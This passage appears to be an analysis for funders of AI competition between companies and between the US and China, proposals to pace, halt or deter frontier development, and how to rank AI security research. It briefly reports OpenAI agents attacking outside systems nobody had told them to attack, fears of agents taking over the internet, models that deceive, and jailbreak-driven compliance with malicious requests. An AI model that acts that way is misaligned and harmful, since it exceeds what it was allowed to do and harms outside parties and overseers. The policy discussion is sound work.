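Other conduct looks like racing but has an ordinary commercial explanation. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) takes this as a sign that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another will step in. That is probably right, but OpenAI may well have wanted the contract regardless of what it believed about its rivals.

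The distinction between ordinary competition and racing, which is driven by fear of competitors, also applies to what employees say. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many staff no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. Some fear that executives will choose profit over safety. If they are right about the motive, the problem is mostly ordinary competition. A researcher named Marks, whom Fortune (2026) quoted in September, said that companies keep building both because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

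Both companies told Mills they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. If these accounts are accurate, neither company is intent only on speed.

Unreleased models can also speed up a race. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called "Model 2", but its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell. If such models help build their successors, a company can advance at full speed without releasing them, so release dates are becoming a poor guide to how hard companies are racing.

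Executives often say they would like to slow down but can't do it alone. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested this. In a June 2026 paper quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Anthropic warned that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. Such statements could be excuses, so a company's support for a specific, binding limit that would cost it money is better evidence that it wants to slow down.

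Fear of rivals seems to influence at least Anthropic's decisions about future safeguards. The evidence here doesn't show how much slower any company would go without that fear, and the 2026 delays suggest it isn't the only consideration.

### How far China is behind

Talk of a race between states centres on the United States and China. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, estimated in late 2026 that the best Chinese models were about six and a half months behind the best American ones, based on scores across dozens of tests.

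China is less far behind the United States in AI than the difference in hardware would suggest. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, which researchers estimate should by itself put China about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, closes about half the gap. That helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

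Such figures can mislead. They compare only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger ones that they haven't released, so the American lead may be longer than it appears. A model trained to imitate another's answers may also do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work. If progress speeds up, a six-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability than it does now.

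If the United States paused, Chinese companies could draw level in six and a half months only if they kept up their present pace, which comes partly from copying American models. Overtaking the United States would take longer, because they would then have no better models to copy. They also depend on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

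American officials nevertheless treat the gap as a reason to hurry. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that every month counts when the lead is only six to nine months. In September 2026, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record. In 2024, a congressional commission had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

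### Whether talk of a race creates one

Sceptics reply that China may not be racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that China is trying to get there first. They quote the AI governance scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Some of them believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that favour speed.

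China's conduct gives this view some support. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it because it wanted to protect China's own chip industry. A government that believed every month mattered would probably have taken the chips. Most leading Chinese developers also let anyone download their best models, which fits poorly with pursuing a decisive secret advantage but makes sense for companies that are behind and trying to win users.

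American policy isn't consistent with a race either. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while warning that every month counted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" and that the right response is to sell it more chips. He argues that this keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, though 80,000 Hours points out that it also benefits his business.

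The Cold War "missile gap" shows how a mistaken belief can feed an arms race. In the late 1950s, American politicians and Air Force analysts warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few and the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. The buildup had other causes too, including Soviet leaders' boasts about missiles they didn't have and the Cuban missile crisis, which gave them their own reasons to build more. Satellites can't measure AI capability, so a false belief about it could last longer.

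The best reply to the sceptics is that public statements reveal little about what a government wants or will want later. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 news report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies are certainly trying to keep up. In 2025 four engineers flew with suitcases full of hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented American chips, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. A follower this determined will soon have the leader's dangerous abilities, even if it never tries to come first.

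That is a good reason to prepare for capable Chinese models, but it doesn't show that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did. The public evidence is consistent with China competing hard in AI but not yet racing for superintelligence. Even so, the United States can be racing if its beliefs about China lead it to go faster. If China's leaders come to believe the Americans are serious, they may decide they have to race too.

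### Signs that racing is getting worse

None of the signs below is conclusive, because each also has an innocent explanation.

| What to watch | What would suggest more racing | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | A company weakens a safeguard it already has and cites a rival | It has changed its view of the threat |
| Time from the end of training to release or heavy internal use | The time shrinks while the number of risks to test grows | Automated tests have become faster |
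| Reactions to a rival's delay | Other companies speed up | Their launches were due anyway |
| Unreleased models | Staff use them for AI research before the tests required for release | The company has separate, adequate checks for internal use |
| Government conduct | A state gives up other goals for speed, or makes AI research secret | It wants to protect trade secrets |

Safety frameworks are the easiest to track, since companies publish them and Anthropic lists the changes in each version. So far Anthropic has used competition to justify promising less in future, but not to remove existing protections. Removing them would be much more worrying. To learn about testing times and the use of unreleased models, a funder will usually have to ask the companies or their outside evaluators.

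Developers' reactions to a rival's delay are the most informative evidence about racing, because they come closest to showing what a developer does when others hold back. When OpenAI decided to slow Astra, Anthropic didn't announce a matching pause. But the two companies were judging different models, and OpenAI had given no assurance about how long it would wait. A delay with a stated length and outside verification would be a much better test.

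## Ways to ease the race, and the research each one needs

A funder has to decide how to ease the race before choosing which research to fund, because different approaches need different research. For example, a project that could keep even the best foreign intelligence services out of American AI companies would help the United States hold on to its lead. But it would undermine a strategy of deterrence, which works only if each state can see into the other's AI projects and disrupt them.

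### Keep a lead and spend it on safety

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues for a large American lead. If Chinese companies are level or close behind, Anthropic argues, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also give it more influence in safety talks with China. Anthropic also doesn't want the Chinese Communist Party to be the first to control systems that could automate repression or shift the military balance.

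Anthropic points to weaker precautions in China. As of last year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer American leadership for now, but they don't show that a leader would use its lead to slow down. Anthropic would also profit from restrictions on its competitors.

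The lead depends mostly on chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic therefore wants tighter export controls and action against distillation. Security researchers can help by making models harder to steal or distil and finding ways to trace chips after they are sold.

Rendall and colleagues object that trying to stay ahead can provoke the rival. A government might fear that an opponent's AI will soon be able to find its missile submarines, and act first. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures, but a mistaken fear is enough to make a state quicker to use force. China also has grounds for suspicion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern about anyone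 misusing advanced AI turned into a policy of slowing China, with sweeping export controls from October 2022.

Supporters can answer that a lead gives developers time to be cautious. Anthropic's current policy, for instance, commits it to delay a highly capable but unsafe model only while no competitor is close. The usable lead may also be longer than it looks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that model quality depends mainly on computing power, where the United States has a large advantage. Safety measures that use little computing power are therefore unlikely to eliminate the American lead.

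### Slow down by agreement or by law

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. In the letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that AI may soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

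Two months later, Amodei (2026) did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The other was an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies' systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

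He doesn't propose to stop training models. Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its promises and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
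2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei suggested discussing a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

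Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. OpenAI had already paused training of its Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. So a company can slow down alone for a while. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. OpenAI argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide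 the pace. But in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

#### Conditions for slowing down

The Institute for Progress takes the employees' concerns seriously but objects that "pacing" could mean almost anything, including delays to new medicines and economic growth. It proposes a conditional version, in which the government and companies would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences, or wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

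The Institute sets five conditions for any preparatory policy. It should:

- target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or have clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

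Its 23 recommendations fall into seven areas.

| Area | Number | What the Institute for Progress recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish more about how far AI automates their research; Congress requires them to report incidents and protects whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | 3 | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, gets at least $84 million a year; agencies get clear roles; intelligence services watch foreign AI projects |
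| Risk strategy | 1 | CAISI writes guidelines for a sudden jump in capabilities |
| Verification | 6 | A public-private consortium funds prototypes, test hardware, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre; federal research agencies start programmes; intelligence services learn to monitor foreign computing power |
| Resilience | 2 | Agencies and Congress invest in cybersecurity and in defences against biological threats |
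| American lead | 7 | The government tightens controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, tracks sales, counters distillation, sets guidelines for protecting model weights, and makes room for more power plants and data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | The United States and China develop risk guidelines and prepare verification; national AI institutes work together |

The Institute thus combines pacing with keeping a lead, and makes more recommendations about the lead than about anything else. Its staff are less sure about pacing than Amodei is. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

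#### How much safety a year can buy

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers what the United States could do by law alone. Gan describes four options from it:

- Developers temporarily stop improving frontier models and use their computing power to serve customers.
- They reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, 70 and 25 percent in the example.
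- They may use only models at least nine months behind their best ones for AI research.
- They may not exceed a maximum risk of existential catastrophe, for example 1 percent a month per company, which outside assessors would judge.

A regulator enforcing minimum shares has to tell safety research from capability research, which is hard because the two overlap. Enforcing a maximum risk instead requires measuring the risk.

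Gan calculates whether a regulator could keep the risk under a ceiling of about 5 percent a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. In this example, development at full speed would take 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months in all. Without new safety knowledge, the monthly hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, and researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months, within the 30 available. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both limits.

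A developer could spend the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power would quadruple in that time, so it could then follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The risk of catastrophe would drop from 75 to 8 percent, even if safety research were only 69 percent as productive as assumed. However, customers would get nothing for 30 months.

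Slowing down could even be harmful if safety research achieved nothing, because it would prolong the exposure. In the same example, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. The inputs are again mostly judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A funder who favours pacing therefore has good reason to pay for that measurement as well as for safety research.

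A national law would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on, an objection the Institute for Progress accepts. It thinks the government could enforce pacing at home today by threatening ordinary legal action, but that an agreement with China needs much better verification. Until verification improves, a domestic slowdown can last only about as long as the American lead.

### The White House accord

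On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI develop frontier models, and Nvidia makes the chips. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
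2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely and that Amodei called it "a start". None of the four layers limits speed, so a company could pass every check while advancing as fast as it liked. The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals wouldn't learn from them whether the company had slowed down.

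### Halt development under international verification

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the belief that developers have no reliable way to control AI much smarter than people. If that is right, it doesn't matter which country builds such a system first, because people would lose control of it either way. The team wants governments to stop frontier development until researchers have good reason to be confident that it is safe to resume, which could take decades.

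The immediate proposal is an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development everywhere if governments decide to. The MIRI team argues that even people who doubt its predictions should want this option, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats. Of the team's four scenarios, a halt is the only one it rates as having a low risk of losing control. It also rates the risks of misuse and war under a halt as low. These ratings are the team's own judgements and assume that the halt works. The team concedes that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI.

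The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how access to advanced chips could give states a reason to accept limits. An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate couldn't import the chips. But the plan would still allow the United States and its allies to train frontier models in a joint project, so China might see it as a way to lock in an American lead.

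Cheating is the most serious practical problem. The Institute for Progress thinks that a reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Less intrusive ways to verify compliance exist only in early form, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people worldwide work on them. An agreement also has to cover undeclared data centres. If better algorithms let a small cluster of chips do what once took a huge data centre, controls on chips will catch less, so protecting algorithmic insights is useful for a halt too.

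A pause could also create danger later, because companies that keep adding chips while they wait can advance very quickly once it ends. In Gan's model, the effect on risk depends on when the pause begins. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because people spend the pause with a fairly safe AI model and developers then pass through the dangerous stages faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, when the AI models in use are already dangerous. These results assume that a sudden jump in capability is no riskier than the same gain spread over many months, which is doubtful.

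The MIRI team responds to such doubts by arguing that governments should build the off switch now and decide later whether to use it. Its agenda contains about 400 research questions. Some of the most useful for a security funder are how much computing power frontier models will need, which computers inspectors would have to watch during a halt, and what companies and governments should do in an AI emergency.

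### Deter rivals by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that no major state would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would sabotage the project first, by a covert cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. If every state knows this, a bid for dominance is pointless. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and unlike a treaty, it doesn't require states to trust each other.

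The Center for AI Safety Action Fund recommends that the United States and its allies gather more intelligence on foreign frontier AI and develop cyber weapons that could credibly deter dangerous projects. These are mostly jobs for governments, so a philanthropic funder could more plausibly support research on how states can recognise a bid for dominance and signal limits without starting a war.

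The MIRI team doubts that deterrence would be stable. It requires each state to see what the other is building and be able to stop it. That is probably possible while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it may not stay possible. Security also has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, yet weak enough to let rival states in. That rules out SL5 on RAND's scale, the level a country would want if it hoped to keep its lead. It is hard to see how a company could keep its security in that narrow range, especially as AI strengthens both attack and defence.

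War is the other danger, and the MIRI team rates its risk as high, the same as in a national race for dominance. Rendall and colleagues write that war could begin if a state doesn't know a rival has compromised its systems, because both sides may then enter a confrontation believing they can win. A government could also mistake a large commercial training run for a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the threat exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, because states can already attack each other's data centres. If so, clearer limits and better information would make the present situation safer. That is a good argument for research on avoiding miscalculation, but a much weaker one for building new means of sabotage.

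### Make society harder to harm

The Institute for Progress defines resilience as the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. The US government restricted the model's release. The Institute argues that the restrictions would have been unnecessary if the country's software had been highly secure and defenders had been able to repair new flaws quickly. With more resilience, AI can therefore become more capable before anyone has to slow down.

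Stronger defences could also ease the race, because a state has less to fear from coming second if its hospitals and power grid can withstand an attack by the winner's AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this amounts to lower enmity, which makes both teams more careful. Unlike a treaty, defences also don't require a rival's consent.

Defenders have little time, because in August 2026 the Institute expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. But repairs can be fast. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

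Resilience will probably protect less against pandemics than against cyberattacks. The MIRI team is pessimistic about relying on defence because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. The Institute for Progress agrees that attackers have the advantage, because they mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, equipment and time. It sensibly concludes that governments should start early, since they can stockpile masks or set up screening of DNA orders before they know exactly what the threat will be. Resilience also does little about the commercial rewards for coming first, or about a superintelligent system that escapes control.

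### Research that serves several approaches

A funder unsure which approach governments will choose can favour research that is useful under several. For example, measuring the effect of safety research would help a leader use its lead, a regulator set the pace, and governments decide when to end a halt. Tools for sabotage have the narrowest use and could make agreement harder by giving rivals a reason to hide their data centres.

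| Research | Approaches it serves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for disrupting a rival's AI project | Deterrence only | May provoke retaliation |
| Ways to detect and block distillation | Mainly keeping a lead | Makes the lead more valuable, and so more worth racing for |
| Ways to tell safety research from capability research | Mainly pacing | The two overlap |
| Plans for shutting down AI projects in an emergency | A halt, pacing | Useless unless companies and governments agree to follow them |
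| Measurements of how much safety research lowers risk | Keeping a lead, pacing, a halt | Results from today's models may not hold for later ones |
| Protection of model weights and algorithmic insights | Keeping a lead, pacing, a halt, resilience | Weakens deterrence if it keeps out the most capable states |
| Ways to check what data centres are doing | Pacing, a halt, deterrence | Inspectors have to know where the data centres are |
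| Ways to trace chips and find undeclared data centres | Keeping a lead, pacing, a halt, deterrence | A rival may take it for preparation for an attack |
| Defensive research | Resilience; also buys time under every other approach | Some tools help attackers too |

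## How to rank security problems for funding

Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few advisers can find and vet projects for them, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving. A funder without such an adviser will probably turn to a published ranking. Three recent rankings cover AI security, but they differ on what to fund first, mostly because they measure different things.

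### Three ways to set priorities

Gekker and colleagues began with five interviews and a preliminary list of 60 projects. They then invited 14 experts to a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The experts proposed more projects and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, including organisational difficulty and coordination as well as money. Two researchers then searched for existing work on each project from roughly the past five years, ignoring student projects, hackathon demonstrations and anything else too small to make substantial progress.

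The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, surveyed a larger group. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did. They said how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

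- Importance: solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The survey multiplies the two averages to give each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

Chaver worked alone and calls the result a "relatively shallow investigation" and a personal opinion. Chaver listed the organisations in each area, estimated how many people they had on relevant projects, and looked for important problems with few people working on them. The shortlist has five problems: protecting models from theft and tampering, controlling who can use AI for harm, verifying what computing hardware is doing, and two that concern containing AI systems. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done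 significant work on the five, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time.

| Area | On the shortlist? | People Chaver counted |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and algorithmic insights from theft | Yes | 30–40 |
| Preventing sabotage and tampering during development | Yes | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use models and chips | Yes | 2–10 |
| Verifying what data centres are computing | Yes | 20–30 |
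| Containing AI systems (two problems) | Yes | 6–20 |
| Measuring models' hacking abilities | No | 70–80 |
| Securing AI-generated code | No | 120–150 |
| Securing critical infrastructure | No | 150–200 |

These numbers are rough because they include part-time contributors and probably miss unpublished work. That omission may matter most for theft, since developers have good reason not to describe their defences. But the differences between areas are large enough to remain even if the counts are far off. Even if Chaver missed half the people working on verification, several times as many would still be working on critical infrastructure.

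An area may have few people working on it for reasons other than a lack of money. Chaver thinks the shortlisted problems mainly need experienced security engineers, people who know AI hardware and infrastructure, and people who can write standards. If those people already have jobs they like, a new grant may just move them from one neglected problem to another. An area can also be empty because the problem is too hard, an objection Chaver considers reasonable.

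### Dividing importance by effort

Gekker and colleagues combine their three measurements in one formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The "+1" is the new project that somebody might fund. The formula assumes that all projects in an area contribute equally, so a new project gets credit for the whole value if it is the only one, half if there is one other, and a tenth if there are nine others.

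The cost-effectiveness formula can reverse a ranking based on importance. Confidential computing, which protects model weights while a chip is using them, has the fourth-highest importance score of 68 projects (42.73) but a cost-effectiveness score of only 0.02. A shared resource hub (an open, curated collection of security tools and guidance) scores only 8.75 on importance but ranks first on cost-effectiveness, with 2.29.

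Dividing one published score by the other gives the formula's denominator, even though the paper's appendices don't list the effort ratings or the number of existing projects. The denominator is 3.8 for the hub (8.75 ÷ 2.29) and about 2,140 for confidential computing (42.73 ÷ 0.02). The second figure could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 2,850, because a score between 0.015 and 0.025 would be rounded to 0.02.

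Confidential computing is therefore almost five times as important as the hub, but its importance is divided by a number 450 to 750 times as large, which makes the hub roughly 90 to 150 times as cost-effective.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing projects + 1), worked back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
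| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Sharing government intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | 330 |
| Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 | 1,000–1,400 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | 1,700–2,850 |

Confidential computing would have missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness even if every expert had given it the top rating for importance. Its importance would then have been 100 and its cost-effectiveness at most 0.06, while the tenth-highest score was 0.51.

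A funder would want to know whether the divisor is large because the problem is difficult or because the field is crowded. An effort rating of 50 with 42 existing projects and a rating of 100 with 20 projects would both give about the right number. A large, long-term grant might be right if the main reason is difficulty, but the money may do more elsewhere if it is crowding. Crowding must account for at least some of the divisor's size, because Gekker and colleagues describe large collaborations between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, and the main chip makers already sell suitable hardware.

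The assumption of equal credit also fits some projects better than others. Readers need one good resource hub, so a second would probably add much less than half of the two hubs' combined value. Confidential computing has many separate parts, and some are missing. For example, there is no common standard for checking that the protections on different manufacturers' chips are switched on and working. A small project that supplied this standard could be worth more than many of the existing projects, but the formula gives it the same low score as the rest of the area.

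Writing a report costs much less than building a secure data centre, so ranking them as one project makes the report look too expensive. This is a reason to break a hard problem into pieces before ranking it. Chaver gives two examples of research that began with a proposal and led to practical results. RAND's report on securing model weights became a voluntary industry standard, and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to it. IAPS promoted the idea of checking where AI chips are located, and Nvidia later developed it as a feature.

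The formula also doesn't show how much money a project can use. Gekker and colleagues think one person or a small team could start the hub. The hub may be an excellent first grant, but it would use only a small part of a $50 million budget.

### How much one expert can change

Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a much steeper scale before averaging them. A rating of 1 became −10, 2 became 0, 3 became 1, 4 became 10, and 5 became 100. They based these values on the wording of the guide the experts used.

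One 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s. If all 14 experts rate a project and one changes a 4 to a 5, the average rises by 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14). The ten highest importance scores run from 35.20 to 46.89, so two such changes could move a project from tenth place to first.

In practice the effect can be larger, because experts could skip projects. The published average and spread for confidential computing match eleven ratings, four 5s and seven 4s. Everyone who rated it considered it important, yet changing a single 4 to a 5 would have moved it from fourth place to first, and changing a single 5 to a 4 would have dropped it to tenth.

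The hub's first place on cost-effectiveness is even more fragile. Its scores match twelve ratings: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. After conversion these add up to 105 points, 100 of which come from the person who gave the 5. If that person had given a 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness 0.33, too low for the top ten. Its cost-effectiveness would still have been at least 13 times that of confidential computing, since that comparison depends mostly on the divisors.

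The ranking of the protocols for auditing AI companies is less sensitive to individual scores. They would have stayed second on cost-effectiveness even if one of the four experts who gave them a 5 had given them a 4. They are also the only project with a top-ten score on both measures. Readers could easily overlook this because the published cost-effectiveness list omits the protocols.

There is a decent argument for a steep scale. On the original scale, confidential computing averages 4.4 and the hub 2.75, which would make confidential computing only 1.6 times as important. Few people who work on AI security would believe that. But a steep scale is risky with so few raters, and Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify extreme ratings. A funder who repeats the exercise could keep the steep scale, but should publish every rating and check which results depend on one person.

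The IAPS survey uses the ordinary 1-to-5 scale, so a single enthusiast has less influence on the score. But the scores are close together, so small changes can still move an area many places. Only four people rated weight security, and their averages were 4.50 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. The product, 14.63, ranks it 31st of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. If one of the four had rated tractability a point higher, it would have come 22nd. The top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, got its perfect importance score from just three people.

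A deeper problem with the survey is that different people rated different areas. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and respondents then chose which areas to rate. If interpretability researchers are more optimistic than hardware engineers, interpretability will rank higher even if it is no more promising. The workshop avoided most of this problem by having one group rate everything, although its members knew some areas better than others.

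### Where the rankings agree and differ

All three rankings rate protecting model weights as important but hard. It is part of the first problem on Chaver's shortlist. The IAPS respondents rated weight security highly and gave confidential computing 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. In the RAND and Irregular agenda, the tamper-proof module for weights is among the ten most important projects and has a cost-effectiveness of 0.03.

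Much of the difficulty comes from the time needed. Gekker and colleagues think AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but expect SL5 to take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. SL5 work will therefore look unpromising to a funder who asks what $10 million can achieve in two years. O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for this kind of security engineering.

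The agreement across such different methods is more convincing than any single score. But it isn't fully independent evidence, because RAND's earlier work on model weights influenced how the whole field thinks about the problem.

The clearest disagreement is about testing models for dangerous abilities. Six of the ten most promising areas in the IAPS survey involve better tests of this kind, and tests of hacking ability rank fifth. Chaver considers those tests important but leaves them off the shortlist because they already have enough money, talent and attention. Both may be right, since the survey didn't account for existing work. Its respondents also knew more about models than about securing them. Of the 43 who described their background, 84 percent worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and only one worked mainly for a government.

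Other disagreements arise because people use the same label for different work. Specifications for red-teaming score very well in the RAND and Irregular agenda, while Chaver lists AI red-teaming among the well-resourced areas. In the agenda, red-teaming means simulated attacks on an AI company by a team as capable as a leading state's intelligence service, which no commercial provider can fully offer. Chaver probably means trying to make a model misbehave, which is much more common. A funder should compare project descriptions before comparing scores.

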